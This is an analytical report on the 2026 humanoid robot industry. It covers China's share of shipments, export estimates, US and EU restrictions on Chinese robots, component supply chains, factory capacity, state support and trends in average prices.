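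Customs data are only a weak check, because the published breakdown has no line for humanoids. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* reports that China exported 11.32 billion yuan of separately listed robot products in the first quarter of 2026. Cleaning robots made up 7.75 billion yuan of that and industrial robots 3.16 billion, which leaves about 410 million yuan, or $61 million, for all other listed types combined.

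At IDC's average price, 4,300 exported humanoids would be worth about $127 million over the half-year, or $64 million a quarter. That is slightly more than the whole remainder, which presumably covers other kinds of robot too. Exporters may have sold mostly cheap models, or shipped more in the second quarter than the first. Customs officers may record many humanoids under headings outside these totals. If none of these explains the mismatch, IDC's figure for deliveries outside China is too high.

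Unitree earned more than 40% of its revenue overseas in each of the three periods in its prospectus, according to *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026). If Unitree also sold 40% of its humanoids abroad, that would be about 2,000 robots by IDC's count of its shipments, or 2,400 by Smart Analytics Global's.

Unitree alone could account for nearly all Chinese exports under the second count, but under IDC's count, other Chinese makers would have to supply another 2,300. The 40% is only a rough guide because Unitree also earns revenue from four-legged robots and components, and foreign customers may choose more expensive versions.

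If AgiBot holds over 45% of the Chinese market, as Gasgoo reports, it had almost no robots left to export, so little of that 2,300 can have come from it. Yet Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) quotes Yao Maoqing, a partner at the company, as saying that it began delivering to overseas customers in 2025. AgiBot also opened a robot experience centre in Malaysia in January 2026. Its exports may still have been tiny in the first half of the year, or the 45% may be too high.

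If AgiBot exported no robots, Chinese makers other than AgiBot and Unitree would have had to export more than a fifth of theirs to reach IDC's export total. That is possible for sellers of research and educational models, but no published company figures confirm it. The evidence fits Smart Analytics Global's lower export figure better.

The United States was the largest overseas destination for Chinese humanoids in 2025, according to the research firm Interact Analysis, which Liu cites. Ma reports that the US share of Unitree's revenue fell from 18.39% and 19.54% in the first two periods covered by its prospectus to 13.30% in the latest. Overseas markets together stayed above 40% of revenue, so the United States now provides no more than a third of Unitree's foreign revenue.

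### Makers outside China

Shipment estimates for the best-known American makers are small and inconsistent. Tarre reports that IDC counted shipments in the tens for Apptronik, Figure AI and Agility Robotics in 2025. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* gives 150 to 500 each for a group that includes Figure AI, Agility and Tesla. Rzeczpospolita gives a total of 450 for those three, an average of 150 each.

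The larger estimates may include robots in trials or in the makers' own buildings. For the first half of 2026, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reports only that AgiBot's and Unitree's volumes were far larger than those of Tesla, Figure AI and Agility.

**Figure AI**, based in San Jose, California, again shipped only tens of robots in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count. Rzeczpospolita reports that Figure's robots work in BMW plants. BMW is an outside customer, so these deliveries can count as shipments.

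IDC has not published a shipment count for Tesla for either year. The company plans to use its humanoid, Optimus, on assembly lines. Robots it keeps for its own factories do not count as shipments, so Tesla could build thousands without changing the 95% share.

**Agility Robotics** was still largely running pilot tests in 2025, according to IDC. Yeniçağ groups it with companies that were still focused on developing products in 2026 rather than shipping widely.

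**Apptronik** was at a similar stage. It works with Mercedes-Benz, but IDC put its 2025 shipments only in the tens, and Yeniçağ places it in the development group for 2026.

1X, a company with Norwegian roots that is developing a home robot, is also in that group. IDC's published figures don't include a number for it.

Boston Dynamics has belonged to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai since 2021. Rzeczpospolita reports that the company only recently presented the first commercial version of its Atlas humanoid, which Hyundai is testing in its own car plants. IDC could count a transfer from a subsidiary to its parent as a delivery or as internal use, and its free text does not specify which.

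If the Chinese share is 95%, as IDC reports, makers outside China shipped 1,250 robots. These six companies cannot account for most of them. If the six shipped 200 between them, a generous estimate given the evidence, either the other 1,050 came from companies that the coverage does not name or the Chinese share is higher than 95%. Yeniçağ gives it as "more than 95%", and it would be about 99% if those 200 were the only robots shipped by makers outside China.

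### Robots that makers keep for themselves

Counting the robots that makers keep in their own factories would lower the Chinese share, but not by much unless there were far more of them than anyone has reported. The table shows the effect of adding different numbers of these robots to IDC's total, assuming that they all belong to makers outside China.

| Robots kept by makers outside China | Chinese share of the enlarged total (calculated) |
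|---|---|
| none | 95% |
| 500 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 2,000 | 88% |
| 5,000 | 79% |

Rzeczpospolita's figure of 450 robots for Tesla, Figure AI and Agility covers all of 2025. Even if the makers had kept all 450, keeping 1,000 in six months would be more than four times that rate. A rapid increase at Tesla could bring the number kept to 1,000 or more, but no published count shows this.

A fair comparison would also include robots that Chinese makers keep. AgiBot made about 1,200 more robots than IDC counted as shipped. Adding all of those to the Chinese total and 1,000 to the non-Chinese total would put China's share at about 92%.

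The exclusion may matter more later, because Tesla and Hyundai could each put thousands of humanoids to work in their own factories without needing outside customers. If they do, shipment counts will increasingly understate American and South Korean production.

### Does volume bring a lasting lead?

Some observers expect China's volume to reinforce itself. The Next Web argues that the country building the most robots will collect the most operating data, cut costs fastest and secure the best relationships with suppliers. TechRepublic describes a similar loop, in which makers use experience from robots working in factories and warehouses to improve the next design. According to Rzeczpospolita, Chinese makers are willing to sell robots with unfinished software to get operating data sooner.

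Patents partly support this view. Liu cites a July 2026 ranking of humanoid start-ups by patent strength from LexisNexis, a legal research company. Chinese firms took the first five places, ahead of Figure AI and Germany's Agile Robots. China's position therefore depends on more than assembly, although a company with strong patents may still make unreliable robots.

The opposing argument is that software will decide the market. The Next Web also points out that many Chinese robots are better at demonstrations and dances than at dependable work, and that American AI models could blunt China's manufacturing advantage. Smart Analytics Global lists training data, AI models, reliability and accurate handling among the unsolved problems. World Journal reports that IDC expects competition to shift from hardware toward the robots' ability to understand, plan and learn. But Li Junlan, IDC's research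 manager for robotics in China, expects the leading makers to keep clear advantages, according to Tarre.

Part of the disagreement is about what data the extra robots produce. A robot helps to train a better model only if it performs relevant tasks and its maker can obtain the recordings. Data-collection centres exist to produce such recordings, but recordings of a robot repeating a dance on stage are of little use for training a model to pack boxes. China's lead in useful data is therefore probably smaller than its lead in robots.

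The cost argument is stronger because it applies whether the robots dance or load machines. A supplier that makes ten times as many joint motors can spread its tooling costs over all of them.

An American lead in software may also not help American robot makers more than Chinese ones. In June 2026, the US chipmaker Nvidia announced a research and development partnership with Unitree, Liu reports. If American suppliers sell software to Chinese makers, a better AI model can make Chinese robots more useful too. Chinese AI companies are also releasing stronger models of their own. For software to overturn the present shares, the best of it would have to stay out of Chinese robots, or customers would have to be unable to buy those robots, and governments have some control over both.

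### Restrictions on Chinese humanoids

By early December 2026, the United States had one rule in force blocking sales of new Chinese humanoid models. Its other measures were proposals or had not yet changed what anyone could import.

| Measure | Legal status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| US Covered List entry for foreign-made mobile robots | in force since 28 July 2026 | blocks new models that have no exemption |
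| US Proclamation 11077 on robotics and industrial machinery | signed 28 October 2026; no tariffs or quotas yet | orders trade talks and allows later import measures |
| Section 163 of the US annual defence bill | passed by the House in July; final bill still under negotiation in late November | would stop the military buying, leasing or operating Chinese humanoids |
| GUARD Act | proposed in Congress | would put Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots under review for the Covered List |
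| EU Public Procurement Act | proposed 9 September 2026 | would let public buyers reject Chinese bids |

#### The Covered List

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before a company can import or sell them in the United States. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot receive this authorisation. The FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices", including humanoids, to the list after national security agencies judged them an unacceptable risk (FCC, 2026). The agencies warned that foreign powers could use the robots' data to watch Americans, or take control of the machines remotely. They also objected to depending on foreign suppliers.

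The rule applies to new models. Companies can still import and sell models that the FCC authorised earlier, and owners can keep using their robots. Liu's description of China as suddenly cut off from its largest export market is therefore exaggerated. Unitree's G1, H2 and R1 humanoids are all authorised, according to the prospectus that Ma reports on. The company warned investors that its future models might not be authorised, and that the FCC could extend the restrictions to existing ones.

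The effect should grow as the authorised models age. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) explains that a company must keep making an authorised product exactly as the FCC approved it, unless it obtains a waiver. On 22 October, the FCC granted its first hardware waiver for robots, which lets Intel modify automated vehicles in its factories for one year. Certain software updates can continue until at least the start of 2029, according to *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) by the US law firm Mintz. Unitree can therefore keep improving some of the G1's software, but it can't fit better motors to the version it sells in America without a waiver.

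The rule does not name any country, and Conventus Law explains that a robot counts as foreign if it fails the test for a domestic product under US government purchasing rules. According to Mintz, the rule depends on where a robot is made rather than on the maker's nationality. IDC's maker share, however, assigns robots by the nationality of the firm. An American company that builds its humanoids abroad would therefore lower China's share in IDC's count but still need an exemption to sell new models in the United States.

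In practice, the rule is likely to affect mainly Chinese firms. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, another law firm's analysis, notes that China is widely understood to be the target. Ma cites a Reuters report that many suppliers from other countries could expect exemptions. To get an exemption, a company must satisfy the Department of War on security and present a plan to move manufacturing to the United States.

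Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) names American and South Korean firms among the robot companies with exemptions, but no Chinese humanoid maker. Most of the products it names are floor cleaners, factory vehicles and other mobile robots. By late November, 71 companies had exemptions across all product types on the Covered List, including drones and routers, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026).

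China's Ministry of Commerce called the rule discriminatory and threatened countermeasures. Liu Gang, a Chinese economist whom Ma quotes, argues that losing access to cheap Chinese robots could slow American robotics research. That is plausible for laboratories, which are among Unitree's main customers, but they can still buy the authorised models.

#### Tariffs and military purchases

President Trump's proclamation of 28 October, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026), relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. According to The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports*, the president accepted the Commerce Department's finding of such a threat but chose to negotiate first. Officials must report on the talks by about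 26 April 2027. Tariffs or quotas could follow. If they covered parts as well as finished robots, they would also raise costs for American manufacturers that import components.

The FCC's rule does not affect federal government purchases. Section 163 of the defence bill would close part of that gap. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the House had passed the bill. According to VietTimes' *Hạ viện Mỹ thông qua dự luật cấm quân đội sử dụng*, the section covers only the Defence Department and takes its core from Representative John Moolenaar's broader GUARD Act.

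The section was not law in late November. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes negotiators still working on the final bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls its future uncertain after elections that will give Democrats control of Congress.

The GUARD Act remained a proposal. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters argue China is repeating the strategy it used to dominate the drone market. The FCC's decision has since achieved much of what the bill was meant to do about new models, without a vote in Congress.

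#### Europe

The European Commission's proposal covers public contracts in general. Euronews' *European Commission proposes an EU preference in public contracts* (2026) presents it as a way to exclude Chinese firms, although the draft names no country. Public buyers could reject bidders from countries, such as China, that have no relevant procurement agreement with the EU. Global Times' *EU’s procurement act reportedly targets China* adds that they could reject bids with less than 50% of their content from the EU or countries with such agreements. A European robot maker that uses mostly Chinese parts could therefore lose a contract too.

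The European Parliament and the member states must still approve the proposal. If they do, it could affect sales to public universities and research institutes, but private companies could go on buying Chinese humanoids.

#### How far restrictions could move the share

None of these measures affected the first-half figures, because the FCC acted four weeks after the period ended. Even if Chinese firms had lost every sale outside China and nobody had replaced those robots, China's maker share would still have been about 94%.

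If makers outside China had supplied all the missing robots, China's maker share would have fallen much further, to about 78%, the same as its buyer share. Those makers would have had to ship about 5,500 robots in six months, more than four times their total in IDC's figures.

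## How Chinese makers came to build robots by the thousand

Chinese makers could build humanoids in large numbers because factories in China already made most of the parts for other machines, especially electric cars. National and local governments then helped fund production before makers had enough orders to fill their plants. Some important parts still come mainly from abroad, notably precision screws and the computers that run the robots' AI.

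McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the cost of parts for one humanoid at roughly $30,000 to $150,000. It divides that cost as follows, counting most of the hand under actuators and sensors.

| Part | Share of parts cost |
|---|---|
| Joint actuators | 40–60% |
| Sensors | 10–20% |
| Onboard computer and controllers | 10–15% |
| Battery | 5–10% |
| Frame and other structural parts | 5–10% |

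Bank of America analysts estimated the parts for a Chinese-built humanoid at $35,000 in 2025 (Bank of America Institute). Pilot-stage robots, which Fortune (2026) describes as Western-built, cost $90,000 to $100,000. Some of that gap exists because anything costs more to build in small numbers.

The bank's $35,000 cost estimate is higher than IDC's average selling price for the first half of 2026, which was just under $30,000. Either makers sold at a loss or, more probably, most of the robots were simpler than the one in the bank's estimate. Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035* reports that the bank assumed 30 actuators with expensive gears and screws.

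### Joint actuators

An actuator is the unit that moves a joint. Its electric motor spins fast but with little force, so a set of gears called a reducer slows the motion and multiplies the turning force. An encoder measures the joint's angle. A controller compares that angle with the intended one and adjusts the motor, often about a thousand times a second.

Many joints use a harmonic drive, a compact, very precise reducer. Inside it, an oval plug turns within a thin, flexible toothed cup and presses the cup's teeth against a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each turn of the motor shifts the cup by two teeth, so the motor must turn 100 times to turn the joint once. The cup flexes on every turn, so it wears out under continuous heavy loads.

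Some leg joints push and pull instead of rotating. They use a planetary roller screw, in which threaded rollers around a central screw turn rotation into straight-line movement and share the load. Makers need high-precision grinding machines to produce these screws, and a shortage of them limits output, according to *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026), a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3.

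China's share of supply varies by part. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of world capacity at 90% for the permanent magnets in motors, 40% for both encoders and precision bearings, and 30% for the circuit boards that drive motors. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems has about half the market for harmonic drives and Chinese firms have 42%, according to the trade site humanoid.guide (2026). Chinese firms also assemble 55% of complete actuator modules.

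Other figures suggest much greater dependence on imports. The newsletter The Body Problem cites a November 2025 assessment by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission found that China imported about 70% of its precision actuators and 90% of its ball screws, a related type of screw that uses rolling balls. Both sets of figures can be right, because a company can assemble an actuator in China from imported parts and because the commission looked at robots in general.

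Screws are the clearest weakness. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. The consultancy Bain estimated that roller screws and six-axis force sensors together make up about 40% of a humanoid's production cost, according to Yicai Global's *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says*. Bain expects their prices to fall by 70% to 80% as more companies make them.

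Makers can design around some of these parts. Bezold and colleagues note that many high-force joints combine a motor with a simple planetary reducer, in which small gears circle a central one. Planetary reducers are efficient and strong but have more play between the teeth, which makes the joint less precise. Precision matters less for walking and dancing than for fitting small components together.

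### Hands and sensors

A hand with five working fingers packs many small actuators into very little space. Tesla's humanoid has 28 actuators in its body and 50 more in its latest hands, according to McKinsey. Bezold and colleagues found that hands were the most expensive item in a humanoid. The most advanced hands cost more than $70,000 at European prices for small orders, and cheaper ones usually wear out too soon for industrial work.

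Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by another consultancy, projects a far lower cost at high volume. Under its projection, the hands of an advanced robot would cost $1,400 by 2035, out of $11,000 for all parts. Advanced hands now last less than a year in heavy use, so they will have to become more durable as well as cheaper.

A maker can also leave out dexterous hands. Actuators make up more than 50% of parts cost in simpler models without such hands or advanced sensors, compared with more than 30% in the best-equipped robots, according to Interact Analysis figures in *BOM Costs*, a web page by the British robot maker Humanoid.

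Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, help a robot find its way. Inertial sensors detect tilt and acceleration so it can balance. Force and touch sensors help it grip an object without crushing or dropping it.

Cameras and lidar are widely available because cars use them, but force and touch sensors are harder to obtain. Six-axis force sensors, which measure push and twist in every direction, each need careful calibration. Only a few specialists make them, including ATI Industrial Automation of the United States and OnRobot of Denmark. McKinsey expects shortages because the car and consumer electronics industries have created little capacity that robot makers could use.

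### Batteries and onboard computers

Humanoids run on the kind of lithium-ion cells developed for electric cars. Suppliers include China's CATL and FinDreams and South Korea's Samsung and LG. A charge lasts about two to four hours, which is shorter than a factory shift. UBTECH's Walker S2 can change its own battery to keep working.

The onboard computer processes the camera images, runs the AI model and sends instructions to the joints. Most makers use ready-made modules, mainly Nvidia's Jetson series. AgiBot, Unitree, UBTECH, Galbot and EngineAI were among the first companies to receive the latest version, Jetson Thor. Several Chinese firms also train their robots in Nvidia's simulation software.

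This is probably China's most serious dependence, because one foreign company, Nvidia, supplies both the hardware and the tools developers build on. US export controls have focused on chips for data centres, but MERICS warns that they could extend to robot computers as these become more powerful. According to Tao and Zhang, the Committee of 100 reported at the World Robot Conference in August that China could make everything from key chips to finished robots. Even if Chinese robot chips exist, the leading makers still use Nvidia's.

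### What humanoids share with cars, drones and robot dogs

Humanoids need smaller versions of the motors, magnets, power electronics, bearings, batteries and cameras used in electric cars. Suppliers that already have the machinery and trained staff can adapt a product much faster than a company starting from nothing. Car makers have also moved into robotics. GAC uses car-derived batteries in its GoMate robot, and Xpeng's Iron navigates with algorithms from the company's self-driving cars.

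Drones created demand for light brushless motors and inertial sensors. A sensor that keeps a drone level may be too slow or unstable for a walking robot, so makers have to test and adapt these parts too.

Four-legged robots are the machines most similar to humanoids, since their legs also need compact actuators that can absorb repeated impacts. Unitree is the world's largest seller of them. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that the company makes its own motors, reducers, controllers and lidar. Bezold and colleagues list it as a motor supplier alongside Japan's Nidec. Unitree can spread its tooling costs over two kinds of robot, which few humanoid start-ups can do.

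The Chinese lidar maker RoboSense (2026) reported that its lidar sales for "robotics and other applications" rose 510.4% to 282,600 units in the first half of 2026. This category includes lawn mowers and other machines as well as humanoids. Even if every humanoid in IDC's worldwide count had carried one RoboSense lidar, humanoids would have accounted for less than 9% of those units, and the rest would have gone to neighbouring markets. The increase is therefore weak evidence of growth in humanoid sales, but humanoid makers benefit from the lower costs that mower sales make possible.

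RoboSense planned to deliver its first touch sensors by the end of September 2026 and to begin volume deliveries of a joint module in the fourth quarter. Suppliers like RoboSense could reduce China's need for foreign parts.

Makers elsewhere can buy Chinese parts, but trade rules increasingly discourage it. Roland Berger estimates that export controls and US restrictions on Chinese technology make critical components two to three times as expensive. UBTECH's vice president, Pang Jianxin, told Global Times that mass-producing complex components without Chinese suppliers would be extremely difficult unless a company gave up its cost advantage. Pang has an interest in saying so, but Roland Berger's estimate is consistent with his claim.

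### Factories and orders

UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. The plant has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 industrial humanoids a year and can complete one about every ten minutes, according to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*. It mainly makes the two-legged Walker S and the Cruzr series. The plant covers 14,000 square metres and uses production software that UBTECH developed with the German company Siemens.

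The company says robots build robots at the plant. Its humanoids unload pallets, carry parts and feed the line. For final assembly, the plant uses collaborative robot arms, powered lifting aids and rotating worktables. Each humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws of about 50 types, according to Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. Dedicated stations control each screw's depth and tightness.

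At full speed, the plant finishes a robot every ten minutes, but each one takes much longer to make. Testing alone lasts more than four hours, so at least 24 robots must be on test at once (six an hour for four hours).

Several other companies have opened lines of similar size.

| Company and place | Status | Planned yearly capacity | Time between robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | opened September 2026 | over 10,000 | about 10 minutes |
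| Leju and Dongfang Precision, Foshan | opened March 2026 | over 10,000 | 30 minutes |
| Lingyi iTech, Beijing | production began May 2026 | 10,000 at first; 500,000 by 2030 | not given |
| EngineAI, Shenzhen | open | not given | 15 minutes |
| Xpeng | line running; volume production due by end of 2026 | not given | not given |

The figures for Leju come from CnTechPost's *Automated factory capable of building 1 robot every 30 minutes opens* (2026), those for EngineAI from Australian Manufacturing's *New factory in China opens for humanoid robot mass production*, and those for Xpeng from TechNode. Lingyi iTech, a components supplier, assembles and tests robots for other brands. Its targets come from a Reuters investigation that Khaleej Times published as *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026).

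UBTECH and Leju have the same capacity of 10,000 robots a year, but UBTECH needs fewer working hours to reach it. At one robot every ten minutes, UBTECH needs about 1,700 hours, roughly one daytime shift through the year. Leju needs 5,000 hours, or 20 hours a day for 250 days. UBTECH could therefore raise output by adding shifts, if it had the parts and the customers.

Leju first tries out production on a smaller scale. Its pilot line in Shenzhen takes two hours to assemble a research and education robot and can make 500 to 1,000 a year, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Once a design passes certification, production moves to Foshan.

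Actual output is a better measure of AgiBot's and Unitree's production than the capacity of any one line. By the estimates given earlier, AgiBot built at most 9,800 robots in the first half of 2026 and Unitree about 6,600, so both were already producing at a rate of more than 10,000 a year. AgiBot's chief technology officer, Peng Zhihui, credited a maturing supply chain and more standardised manufacturing in a statement by AGIBOT (2026).

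UBTECH and Leju can build far more robots than they sell. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, a pace that would use about 18% of the Liuzhou plant's capacity. IDC counted about 460 Leju robots in the same period. Even if the Foshan line had built all of them after it opened at the end of March, it would have used less than a fifth of its capacity for those three months.

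UBTECH's order book was also small for a plant of this size. Its humanoid orders for 2025 came to 1.4 billion yuan, according to Shenzhen Government Online, which would buy about 1,800 to 2,200 machines at the company's average revenue per full-size robot. UBTECH's revenue from these robots in 2025 and the first half of 2026 was also about 1.4 billion yuan in total, so it had probably delivered most of those orders before the plant opened and needs newer ones to keep the line busy.

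One possible source of demand is UBTECH's new consumer robot, the U1, for which HK01 reports 13,361 orders. Those orders would keep the plant at full capacity for more than a year, but UBTECH doesn't list the U1 among the main products made there. UBTECH also hopes that lower costs will attract customers. It aims to cut production costs by 20% to 30% a year, to less than $20,000 a robot by 2030.

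Gan Xiaobin, an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, gave a still higher forecast for the whole country in July, saying that China would probably make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to China Daily's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026).

### State support for production

The central government first named "embodied intelligence", or AI in machines, in its annual work report in 2025. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 lists it among the industries of the future and calls for ways to fund them and share their risks. A separate plan for AI in manufacturing includes pilot production lines for humanoids.

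The largest published sum is 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years, which MERICS attributes to a national venture capital fund and three regional funds. The money covers many new technologies, and no official breakdown shows how much will go to humanoids.

Local support is easier to connect to production. Some provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of projects to develop automation technology. E-Town, a technology zone in Beijing, offers robot companies sales subsidies, free workspace, computing support and vouchers for training data. Lingyi iTech built its plant there and went from planning to production in four months, which its vice president credited to the city's help. Shenzhen aims to have a $15 billion industry with more than 1,200 companies by 2027, but that target does not show how much the city will spend.

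The industry ministry has also set up a standards committee for humanoids, and it works with local governments on innovation and testing centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Common standards could lower costs considerably, because a supplier that can sell one joint module to ten makers can justify a dedicated production line instead of needing separate tooling for ten custom designs. The innovation centres also develop robots. At the August conference, one backed by national and local government showed a firefighting humanoid that shut off a gas valve without remote control.

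In June 2026, China's industry ministry and the agency that oversees state-owned companies ordered a programme to put robots to work. Tian (2026) reports in *From dance to factory floor* that they want more than 100 valuable applications and 10,000 robots in use by the end of the year. Local governments and state companies had to submit progress reports by the end of November. The robot target equals one year's output from a plant like UBTECH's. Government bodies also buy many humanoids directly.

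### Warnings about overcapacity

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, warned in November 2025 that too many similar robots could squeeze out research and development. It counted more than 150 humanoid companies, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries.

Most of these companies must be very small. On IDC's figures, Chinese makers other than AgiBot and Unitree shipped about 10,000 robots in the first half of 2026, an average of about 70 for each of the other 148 companies. Some of the 150 may make software or parts instead of whole robots, and Fortune reports that Bank of America found just over 50 companies worldwide building humanoids in January. But even if only 50 Chinese companies made humanoids, the 48 outside the top two would have averaged only about 210 each.

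McKinsey describes a deadlock in which suppliers will not invest in high-volume lines while orders are small, and orders stay small while robots are expensive. The case for supporting so many companies starts with the idea that public money can break this deadlock by paying for capacity early. Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Reuters that waste is part of finding out what works under this model. In other industries the model has depressed prices and ruined most companies, but left China with a few that could compete anywhere. Lee also warned that overcapacity is "easy to start but hard to unwind".

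Humanoid designs are still changing, whereas electric cars and solar panels, the usual precedents, were mature products when China expanded production. Roland Berger expects the hardware to settle only around 2028 or 2029 and sees makers moving to new types of motor and reducer. A supplier that builds a large plant for today's harmonic drives could find that customers want something else before it has recovered its costs. Assembly plants face less of this risk because lines like UBTECH's can switch between models. Early investment is therefore riskiest in specialised parts, where China most needs new capacity, and safest in flexible assembly and shared testing.

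Officials repeated their warnings in 2026. On 28 August, the planning agency's spokesperson, Li Chao, told robot companies to avoid blind imitation and a herd mentality, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality* (2026). UBTECH opened its Liuzhou plant 15 days later.

On 9 October, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines against blind investment, bubbles and projects that ignore local conditions. The guidelines criticise local governments for copying each other's industries, according to Xataka's *China lleva años apostando por la IA y los humanoides* (2026). They cover new technologies in general and do not ban investment in them. They also call for wider use of AI in products that include humanoid robots, so local officials can cite the guidelines to justify either building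 another robot plant or refusing one.

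## Prices, revenue and profit

IDC put revenue for the first half of 2026 at over $740 million, up 322.7% on a year earlier. Shipments rose faster, by 432.1%, so the average price fell. Yeniçağ attributes the drop to larger production volumes, but the mix of models also affects the average price.

### From revenue to average price

Revenue grew by a factor of 4.227 and shipments by a factor of 5.321, so revenue per robot fell by about 20.6%, from about $37,300 to $29,600.

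If the average price had stayed at $37,300, the 25,000 robots would have brought in about $930 million, some $190 million more than they did.

### Whether robots are getting steadily cheaper

Average revenue per robot was lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but it didn't fall steadily. IDC's total for 2025 was $440 million from about 18,000 robots, or about $24,400 each, which is less than the average for the first half of 2026. Subtracting the first half of 2025 leaves an average of only about $20,000 for the second half, so the average rose again in 2026.

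A change in the mix of models can move the average this way even if no maker changes its prices. Suppose a full-size humanoid always costs $50,000 and every other model costs $18,000. At those prices, full-size robots would have earned about 41% of revenue in 2025, close to the 41.6% that CGTN (2026) reports from IDC. The table shows how many full-size robots would produce each average.

| Period | Average price | Full-size share of shipments (calculated) | Full-size robots (calculated) |
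|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | $37,300 | 60% | about 2,800 |
| July to December 2025 | $20,000 | 6% | about 800 |
| January to June 2026 | $29,600 | 36% | about 9,100 |

The example shows that the mix could matter a lot, but its result for late 2025 can't be right. UBTECH alone sold about 1,030 full-size humanoids in those six months, up from about 45 in the previous six, which should have raised the average.

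The swing is larger without UBTECH's full-size robots, which brought in roughly $105 million in the second half of 2025. Subtracting their revenue leaves an average of about $36,500 for each of the other robots in IDC's count in the first half of 2025, $13,000 in the second half and $27,100 in the first half of 2026. UBTECH's revenue includes some services that IDC may leave out, but these are unlikely to explain a fall of almost two-thirds followed by a doubling.

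The remaining possible explanations for the dip in the average price are a large batch of very cheap models in late 2025 or an unpublished revision of IDC's 2025 revenue. If the average had fallen evenly from $37,300 to $29,600, 2025 revenue would have been about $620 million, some 40% more than IDC reported. A smaller revision would reduce the dip but not eliminate it.

Frost & Sullivan's figures provide a check that doesn't depend on splitting IDC's annual figures. Yicai Global reports that the consultancy put revenue at $500 million in 2025 and $540 million in the first half of 2026. Its averages are much lower than IDC's because the consultancy includes UBTECH's small educational robots.

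| Frost & Sullivan's count | All of 2025 (calculated) | First half of 2026 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Average for all humanoids | about $14,300 | about $15,000 |
| Average without UBTECH's small robots | about $22,000 | about $26,000 |

Both averages rose. Without the small robots, the increase is about 16%, not far from the 21% rise in IDC's average between 2025 as a whole and the first half of 2026. Although the two firms define the robots differently, both sets of figures show higher revenue per robot in early 2026 than in 2025. IDC's 20.6% fall between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 is correct, but it does not describe a steady trend.

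### What different robots cost

Frost & Sullivan's average of $15,000 combines two very different markets. By its count, UBTECH's 590 million yuan from full-size robots was 26% of world revenue from such machines. That puts the world total at about 2.27 billion yuan, or about 390,000 yuan ($55,000 to $58,000, depending on the exchange rate) for each of the 5,800 full-size humanoids.

The remaining 30,200 robots averaged only about $7,000. Half of those were UBTECH's small educational models, and the other half averaged $13,000 to $14,000.

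That last figure is close to the price of Unitree's G1, a child-sized research and performance robot. Robotics Press' *Unitree Robotics files for $610 million IPO as humanoid robot sales surge* (2026) lists the G1 at about $16,000. The table compares that list price with average revenue for other groups of robots, converting yuan at about 7.2 to the dollar for 2025 and 6.8 for the first half of 2026.

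| Robots | Dollars per robot | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UBTECH's small educational humanoids | about $315 | average revenue, first half of 2026 |
| Unitree G1 | about $16,000 | list price, 2026 |
| All Unitree humanoids | about $23,000 | average revenue, 2025 |
| Full-size humanoids, all makers | $55,000–58,000 | average revenue, first half of 2026 |
| Humanoids for production work, all makers | about $65,000 | average revenue, first half of 2026 |
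| UBTECH's full-size humanoids | about $94,000 | average revenue with services, first half of 2026 |

*Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%*, an article on a Russian technology site, warns against calculating a robot's price from UBTECH's revenue, because that revenue includes services such as setting up robots for a customer's task, operating them remotely and collecting data. A customer who buys only the machine probably pays less than the average of $94,000.

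Even so, UBTECH's average is nearly twice the average for other makers of full-size robots, which works out at about 340,000 yuan ($50,000). UBTECH may sell better-equipped robots, more services with each one, or both.

#### How prices have moved

The G1's price appears to have held steady. Robotics Press gives $16,000 both in estimates from before Unitree applied to list its shares and in its account of the application. This is weak evidence on its own, but Unitree's draft prospectus (2026), dated May, reports no major change in the selling prices of its main products since the end of 2025.

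Prices of humanoid robots for production work have barely changed. Yicai Global reports that Frost & Sullivan counted 700 of these robots worth $47 million in 2025 and 1,200 worth $78 million in the first half of 2026. The average price fell 3%, from about $67,000 to $65,000.

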